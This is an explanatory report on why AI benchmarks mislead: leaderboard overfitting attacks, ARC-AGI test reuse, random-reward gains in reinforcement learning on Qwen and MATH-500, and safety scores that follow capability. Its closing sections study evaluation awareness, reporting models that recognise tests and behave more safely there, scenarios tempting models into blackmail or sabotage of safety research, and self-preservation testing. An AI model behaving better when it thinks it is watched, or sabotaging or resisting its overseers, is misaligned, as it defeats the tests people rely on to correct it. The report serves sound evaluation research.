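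|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

None of the final routers ranked first on the held-back questions, so the attack produced wrong rankings as well as inflated scores. Its chance gains went to one router and therefore did not cancel out in the ranking. Even single-score feedback was unsafe on three of the four benchmarks. When Allouah and Duchi required each improvement on HELM Capabilities to exceed 0.5 points, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with single-score feedback but only to 66.8% with feedback on several criteria.

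These figures are for a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and honest developers do not choose between models at random. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But their work shows that the reassuring results from 2019, which came from benchmarks with one main score, cannot be assumed to hold for newer benchmarks.

### Ten thousand scores on a hundred puzzles

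Developers have heavily reused the very small private test set of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles that people find easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report by the organisers of a competition based on the benchmark, says that four competitions since 2019 had used the same 100 private tasks and given participants about 10,000 scores on them. It calls this a significant risk of overfitting, since each score could leak a little information about the hidden tasks.

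The test set was too small even without any leak. With 100 tasks and 10,000 systems chosen in advance, the formula guarantees only that every score is within about 25 percentage points of its true value. This is a worst-case limit, and the actual errors may have been smaller. The organisers identified a risk but did not measure how much overfitting had occurred.

They also found a fault in the tasks. The best single entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one team, and all the teams had used some form of brute-force search. Many of the puzzles were therefore poor tests of abstract reasoning. This problem is separate from adaptive overfitting, because a badly designed task gives misleading results even the first time it is used. Contamination is a third problem, and it can inflate even a model's first score. Hiding the tasks prevents contamination but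 not adaptive overfitting, and neither hiding them nor limiting how many scores teams receive fixes a badly designed task.

For the successor, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers used separate sets of 120 hidden tasks for scores during the competition and for the final result (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Participants cannot adapt to scores they have not seen, so this largely removes the risk of adaptive overfitting from the final result. Chance still affects the final result, because the standard error of a score near 50% on 120 tasks is about 4.6 percentage points.

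New tasks also provide a rough check on earlier progress. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 by March 2026. The newer tasks are more complex, so the difference in scores does not measure overfitting. But a system that had only adapted to the old tasks would not have solved two-thirds of the new ones.

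The survey also reports drops of 10–20% from systems' scores on public tasks to their scores on private ones. Anyone can download the public tasks, so contamination and adaptive overfitting could both contribute, as could differences in difficulty. Plotting the two scores against each other for many systems, as Recht and colleagues did for image classifiers, would help separate these causes, but only 13 of 66 papers in the survey gave both scores.

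## Reinforcement learning results on one model family and one maths benchmark

Image-recognition researchers tested many different models on shared test sets, but in 2025, teams studying how to train language models to reason often shared the model too. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which anyone can download, and reported their gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Many papers found that a very weak training signal could greatly improve a model's reasoning. One team then found that a random signal worked nearly as well as one based on correct answers.

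### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. Each round has three steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers to one problem, for example 16.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become likelier and the rest become less likely.

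The most popular algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It decides how hard to push answer i up or down by calculating the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantages in a group add up to zero. If the rewards are random, training is as likely to make a right answer less probable as more probable, so one would expect the model to learn nothing.

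### One example, no labels, no answer key

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, describe a series of results that made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) look very easy. One team trained on a single problem and reported gains comparable to those from a full dataset. Another used no answer key and rewarded the model's most frequent answer. Several others rewarded the model for confidence. Most of these gains appeared with Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 and two sets of US competition problems, AMC and AIME, and they seldom carried over to Meta's Llama models.

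The evidence came mostly from the Qwen family of models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ten recent papers that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 21 open reasoning models, all descended from Qwen2.5. Researchers still relied on Qwen in the work surveyed by *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which reviewed research on faulty checkers and found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model had used Qwen. These counts don't show how many papers relied on MATH-500.

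### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues kept the training problems and the algorithm fixed and made the reward steadily worse. For the "wrong answers" reward, they used only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. For the random reward, they flipped a coin to decide whether to reward each answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

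| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random choice of answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues then replaced the shared model with others. The random and wrong-answer rewards brought little improvement or lowered scores on the Llama models and on OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. They also tried two of the published methods, training on a single problem and majority vote, on ten models. Both methods gave strong gains on Qwen models and often none on the others.

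The results also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so these figures are much less precise than those for MATH-500.

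### What was there to bring out?

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any real improvement must draw on something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, the model's tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 96%.

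A direct test supports this explanation. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. But the use of code doesn't account for all the gains. When they rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

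*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. That is almost as large as the gain from random rewards.

MATH-500 is also a poor test of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing models can solve nearly all MATH-500 problems before any reinforcement learning if they get about a thousand attempts at each. A higher score on a single attempt may therefore mean only that the model more reliably gives answers it could already find.

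### Had Qwen seen the questions?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected the model had memorised answers. To test for contamination, they gave each model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
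| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's rate of correctly completing the question text falls to zero on the newest benchmarks. Skill at guessing how maths problems end therefore cannot explain its completions of the older problems, which were almost certainly in its training data.

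Contamination does not prove that random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which the model could not have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step expressions. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly ruined the model's performance.

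The experiment fits the contamination explanation, but it changed the task as well as removing contamination. It replaced competition problems with long arithmetic, with answers such as 6490.42220471333. The model would rarely have earned a reward for an exact answer, so the team gave partial credit for close ones. Random rewards may have failed because the problems were new, or because the model was bad at them.

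### Similar gains without leaked questions

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tried to separate these two possibilities. They proposed that weak signals work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the questions. They measured a model's ability at a task by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete truncated questions from the Operation and Puzzle parts of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench. By this measure of ability, both models were good at the Operation tasks and bad at the Puzzle tasks.

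| Model and task | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong-answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, Puzzle | 0.8% | 16.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama, Puzzle | 2.0% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

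Random rewards helped both models on the Operation tasks, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. Leaked questions cannot easily explain this result. Contamination may still account for part of the gain on MATH-500, but the effect can occur without it.

The fit explanation also has problems. Qwen started at 45.2% on the BBH tasks, which Wu, Wang and colleagues class as a poor fit, and at only 27.2% on the Operation tasks, which they class as a good one. On KOR-Bench's Counterfactual tasks, another supposedly good fit, wrong-answer rewards lowered both models' scores. A test of word-for-word completion also cannot show whether a model trained on many similar problems.

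The same study checked the single-example result. On MATH-500, Qwen scored 65.2% after training on one selected problem, close to the 71.0% it scored after training on the full dataset. Two randomly chosen problems, each used alone, did nearly as well (58.7% and 63.0%). On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on the full dataset raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6%, but it scored only 0.8% after training on one selected puzzle. A reader who saw only the MATH-500 results would have concluded that the amount of training data hardly matters.

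### How a random reward can push in one direction

A model might already have memorised answers, a useful habit or general skill, but that doesn't explain how random rewards could bring them out. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, as the explanation.

GRPO updates a model several times on each batch of answers. To prevent sudden changes, it divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model sampled the batch. When this ratio is above 1.2, GRPO discards updates that would raise the token's probability further but keeps those that would lower it. Below 0.8, it does the reverse. Between these limits, the upward and downward updates from random rewards cancel out on average.

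Wu, Zhang and colleagues show the source of the bias with an example. A token with an initial probability of 50% has limits at 40% and 60%. It can reach either, so the two corrections roughly balance. A token with an initial probability of 85% has limits at 68% and 102%. It can never reach the upper limit, so only the lower one can affect it, and that limit biases updates upward. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely therefore become even more likely. The model's score rises if its most likely answers tend to be right and falls if they tend to be wrong.

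Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the algorithm's role by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards under four methods. With two methods that avoid this kind of bias, performance stayed flat, as expected from theory. With GRPO, it rose under one random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) and fell under another. They also built a toy problem with two equally good options and no language model. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a standard unbiased method did not.

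Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways and found no robust improvement from random rewards, although some runs did improve. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

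That calculation is weaker than it looks because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the ordinary part is positive as often as negative and mostly cancels over many updates, so a much smaller push that always favours likely tokens could still have the larger total effect. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that clipping is not necessary for a gain, though some runs will improve by luck when training is this unstable.

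Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose that a model gives G answers and c of them are right. They define the damage as the advantage that right answers lose when random rewards replace correct ones, and show that its average is

c(G − c)/G

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. But this damage equals the total advantage that right answers would have received from correct rewards, so random rewards leave them with no advantage on average. The formula can explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

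Chen and colleagues' most striking case is a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training collapsed at around step 150. It improved by a similar amount with clipping. The gains therefore can't be explained by something specific to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also take them as evidence against contamination, but they report that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

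### Where the dispute stands

Work in 2026 has not settled the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers in the model that appear to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But for these tests, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the contamination account needs to prove, since a model could also improve on a question it had never seen.

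In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation and adds that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Later that year, Gupta and Joshi still listed clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations. They called the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

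More than one explanation is probably right. Contamination was present and could have helped on MATH-500, but the Operation results show that similar gains can occur without it. The algorithm's bias explains how a meaningless reward could favour whatever the model already tends to do, but the runs without clipping suggest at least one other mechanism. Under any of these explanations, a large gain for Qwen on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a reward taught the model anything.

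### Was the starting score too low?

A reported gain also depends on the score measured before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including those on random rewards, a single example and confidence. Most reported much lower starting scores than Qwen's developers or independent evaluations found. Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% and two other papers reported 63.6% and 64.8%.

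Measured from a starting score of 64.3%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2. The model that learned only to use the requested format ends up slightly below its starting score. Chandak and colleagues blame details such as prompts that do not suit the model, programs that fail to find the final answer in the text, unsuitable sampling settings and limits on answer length. Wu, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen's official chat format lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to that format.

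However, these subtractions mix scores from different evaluations. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the analysis, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a reader pointed out that a better evaluation might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, which would leave the gains as large as before. Chandak and colleagues agreed that ideally someone would rescore every model the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader reached a more moderate conclusion, that the papers provide too little evidence for their claims, which seems right.

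Small test sets add a further problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample their answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and up to 13 on the 40 questions of AMC 2023. One more correct answer on AIME is worth 3.3 points, as much as the difference between many competing methods. Other settings mattered as well:

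| What changed during testing | Largest effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature, which controls how varied the answers are | 15 |
| Cut-off for excluding unlikely tokens | 8 |
| Computer hardware | 8 |

When researchers retested several small models under uniform conditions, the improvements that recent papers had reported on AIME 2024 all fell within the range of scores that the starting model produced by chance before reinforcement learning. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs, which removes most of the luck in sampling answers, but every run and every paper still uses the same 30 questions.

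Luck of this kind cannot explain the gains from random rewards on MATH-500, because with 500 questions and a score of about 70%, the standard error is only about two points. The larger danger on this benchmark is a low starting score, which many teams can share if they copy the same prompt and testing software.

### Why two papers can outweigh twenty

In this literature, the shared error came from the model, the questions and often the test settings. A simple calculation shows that agreement was weak evidence under those conditions. It depends on how much more likely a positive result is if a training signal is useful than if it is useless.

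Suppose a useful signal always produces a large gain for Qwen on MATH-500, and a useless one does so 95% of the time. The 95% is invented, but random and wrong-answer rewards both easily produced large gains. Each positive paper then multiplies the odds that the signal is useful by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Twenty positive papers multiply them by about 2.8, even if we treat the papers as independent.

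Now suppose two teams test the signal on two other models, each with a new benchmark, where a useless signal would succeed only 10% of the time and a useful one 80% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that the signal is useful by 8, so two successes multiply them by 64. If both tests succeed, the two papers are far more convincing than the twenty.

The advantage depends on real differences between the tests, so two models that both trained on MATH-500 questions would not provide it. A failure on another model is also harder to interpret than a success. Llama, for example, may fail to benefit from a weak signal either because the signal is useless or because Llama is worse at maths.

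Researchers who can test only one model can still make the test stricter by comparing every new reward with a random one and a format-only one. Gupta and Joshi recommend these comparisons, as well as using several model families and benchmarks newer than the model. The random reward works like a placebo in a drug trial. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but only 7.7 points remain after subtracting the gain from random rewards. On the SynLogic puzzles, Wu, Wang and colleagues raised Qwen's score to 42.6% with correct rewards and to only 10.2% with random ones, so more than 32 points can still be attributed to correct rewards.

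## Safety benchmarks that track capability or reveal themselves as tests

Several AI laboratories may report higher scores on the same safety benchmark even if their new models are no safer for users. New models are usually more capable than older ones, and general ability helps on many safety tests. They are also getting better at telling a test from real use, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Either change could raise scores at every laboratory.

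### Measuring how closely safety follows capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. The title is their name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a range of capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, maths and reasoning.
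2. Put the benchmarks on one scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on that combination is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

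The following scores are invented. They cover five models on two capability tests and two safety tests, and higher is better on all four. The jailbreak test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests that include a trick to get around its training.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.93 | 35 | 60 |
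| B | 50 | 25 | −1.20 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0.47 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 0.73 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 1.93 | 70 | 55 |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 1.32 below in maths. With only two positively correlated benchmarks, principal component analysis gives them equal weight, so the capability score is (−1.41 − 1.32)/√2 = −1.93. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are m models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

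ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1))

On truthfulness, only A and B are out of order, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.90. On the jailbreak test they add up to 26 and the correlation is −0.30. A laboratory that replaced model A with model E could announce that truthfulness had doubled, even if it had done no work on truthfulness.

Five models are too few for a real study. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation of at least 0.90, positive or negative, about one time in twelve.

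### Which safety scores followed capability?

In the real data, the capability score captured 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.40 low. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68.

| What the safety test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
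|---|---|---|
| Answering questions on long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench requests | −0.31 |
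| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

These figures are dated, because the most capable models in the sample were from the generation of Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, and developers have since changed how they train models for safety. The WMDP result also follows from how the test is scored, since correct answers about dangerous biology lower the score. Greater capability therefore could not produce a false improvement on WMDP, but it could hide a real one.

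The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same set of general-knowledge questions. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a direct measure of calibration error correlated with it at 0.20. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so a model that knows more can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

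### Repeats on newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Some tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had more in common with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. The pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024.

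Their clearest case is BBQ, which developers often report as their only measure of bias. One question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, so ten laboratories could all report less bias after improving their models' reasoning. Ren and colleagues had found a weak negative correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions. Newer models may behave differently, or the two teams may have scored different sets of questions.

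Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks tended to rank models similarly when they shared a scoring method, especially when that method was a judge model. A shared scoring method predicted agreement better than a shared topic did. Two benchmarks can therefore appear to confirm each other because they are scored the same way.

Changing the answer format can also move every model's score in the same direction. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a researcher's account of a 2026 experiment, reports that five models gave unbiased answers to 83% of BBQ questions in multiple-choice form and 99.2% of the same questions in open-ended form. Lenient grading of open-ended answers does not easily explain the increase, because scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 9.2 points after the same change.

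For models that act as agents, correlations between benchmarks depend on the metric and the sample of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its correlation with a general-knowledge test was 0.71 when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but 0.16 when the score counted only how often models recognised safe records. With that second way of scoring, the correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models. R-Judge also appeared to trade off against a test of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18.

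Safety tests can also agree because they reward models for being strict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and found that a single "safety" score explained only 47% of the variation between models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so a good score on one adds little evidence to a good score on the other. Models that did well on either tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, with correlations of about −0.7. If many laboratories report better refusal, their models may simply be refusing more requests of every kind.

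### Could a more capable model really be safer?

A safety score can be correct even if it correlates with capability. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which makes its users safer. Ren and colleagues accept this, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post on the same work, also says that some safety properties improve with scale. Ren and colleagues object to crediting safety work for improvements it did not cause, and to assuming that other risks have fallen too. For example, the same medical knowledge could help someone who wants to cause harm.

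The correlation alone does not show whether safety has improved or the test mainly measures ability. A better test measures ability and behaviour separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this for honesty by first establishing what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the model's belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Using accuracy to measure honesty would therefore have made models trained with more compute look more honest, when they tended to be less so.

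Other behavioural tests also give little support to the idea that more capable models are generally safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between safety and size among open models. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in several others. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers 15 recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 was rated 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety.

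Researchers can also compare models of similar ability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests and checked whether each safety score still predicted resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. The score for refusing or failing harmful tasks did, with a correlation of 0.72, although the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. The R-Judge score did not predict resistance after the adjustment. The correlation shows that the harmful-task score measures something beyond general knowledge, but it does not establish safety in general, because the harmful-task and jailbreak tests both concern harmful requests.

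The pattern of mistakes is another check. If a model's wrong answers on BBQ follow the stereotype no more often than they go against it, the more likely cause is poor reasoning, and better reasoning will fix them without reducing bias. To test whether a particular safety technique raised the score, a laboratory can apply it to one model and compare the scores before and after, so that a jump in general ability isn't mistaken for the technique's effect.

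### How well do models recognise tests?

Safety tests usually present artificial situations, and a model that recognises it is being tested may not behave as it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation.

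Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best:

| Developer | AUROC, oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
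| Four open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

Two other studies support the finding with different methods or models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated it on 37 open models from seven families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones.

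Measurements of how well models spot tests can also have a shared error. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, all the models, regardless of developer, tended to classify conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as real use. A study that took most of its real conversations from that model would therefore make every model look better at spotting tests.

Anthropic has reported this problem in its own models. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, says that the share of tests in which the model remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios, and in a passage quoted by the software developer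 Simon Willison, the company wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations of that kind.

### Does recognition make models look safer?

To answer this, researchers have to change how readily a model recognises tests and see whether its behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by turning down internal features that had grown stronger during safety training, including one for fake or suspicious content. With some of these features turned down, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical newsletter post, reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.6.

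Both results suggest that recognising tests made Claude models look safer than they were. But a feature that responds to suspicious content may also help a model notice a harmful request. Turning down that feature could therefore make the model behave worse, even if it would have behaved well in real use.

Evidence from open models is mixed on whether recognising a test affects safety scores. According to a summary by Ram Bharadwaj, the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their safety scores. Another team added such remarks to the written reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, and compared the answers on four benchmarks. Most of the effects were small, and one model, Qwen3-32B, accounted for most of the change on safety questions. This experiment does not rule out a larger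 effect of recognition itself, because models may have settled on an answer before mentioning the test, or may recognise tests without writing it down.

*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a study from Microsoft, changed the internal signal of test recognition instead of the written remarks and found significant effects on safety behaviour that differed between models. This method may not always change recognition as much as researchers intend. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker in situations that resemble tests. Telling the model whether it was in a test changed the marker's frequency more than altering its internal activity did. A small effect on behaviour may therefore mean only that the model still recognised the test.

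Models from all the main developers can recognise tests, but this does not always change their behaviour in the same direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might even behave worse in a test, because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

### Why more repeats do not remove the bias

Suppose that a model behaves safely in a share a of cases when it takes the situation for real, and in a share b when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the test cases, and never mistakes real use for a test, its expected score is

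score = a + r(b − a)

If a model behaves safely at rate a in ordinary use and at rate b when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of the tests, its score differs from a by r(b − a). Suppose a model has a = 80% and b = 95%. If it recognises 20% of the tests, it scores 83%. A successor that recognises 80% of them but is otherwise identical scores 92%. The laboratory reports a nine-point improvement, although the successor is no safer in ordinary use.

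If ten laboratories run the same test on ten such pairs of models, all will find a gain of about nine points. Their results share the same bias, so adding questions or laboratories would not reduce it.

In comparisons between image-recognition models, a shared error cancelled out and left the ranking unchanged. That would happen with safety benchmarks only if recognising the test raised every model's score by the same amount. Models differ in how often they recognise a test, and the newest tend to do so most, so the bias may favour new models over old ones even when a laboratory compares them on identical questions.

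A test that looks like real use would reduce r. One approach, which Li and colleagues attribute to an OpenAI team, removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues extended this to as many as nine messages. They found that judgements of whether a conversation was real still depended on which company's model had written the original, so even a test built from real conversations can contain clues that real use does not.

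### Tests across laboratories

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that they used simulated scenarios to study misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models, including o4-mini, more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. The two findings about o4-mini are compatible because resisting a jailbreak and refusing to help with misuse are different tests.

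The exchange changed who did the testing, which matters because a company has an interest in good results for its own models. Agreement between the two companies is therefore stronger evidence than two reports from one of them. But both used artificial scenarios, so the exchange could not remove bias that arises when models recognise a test.

Government testers face the same difficulty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It also measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. Reporting both results lets readers see that the sabotage results may be biased, though it does not correct the bias.

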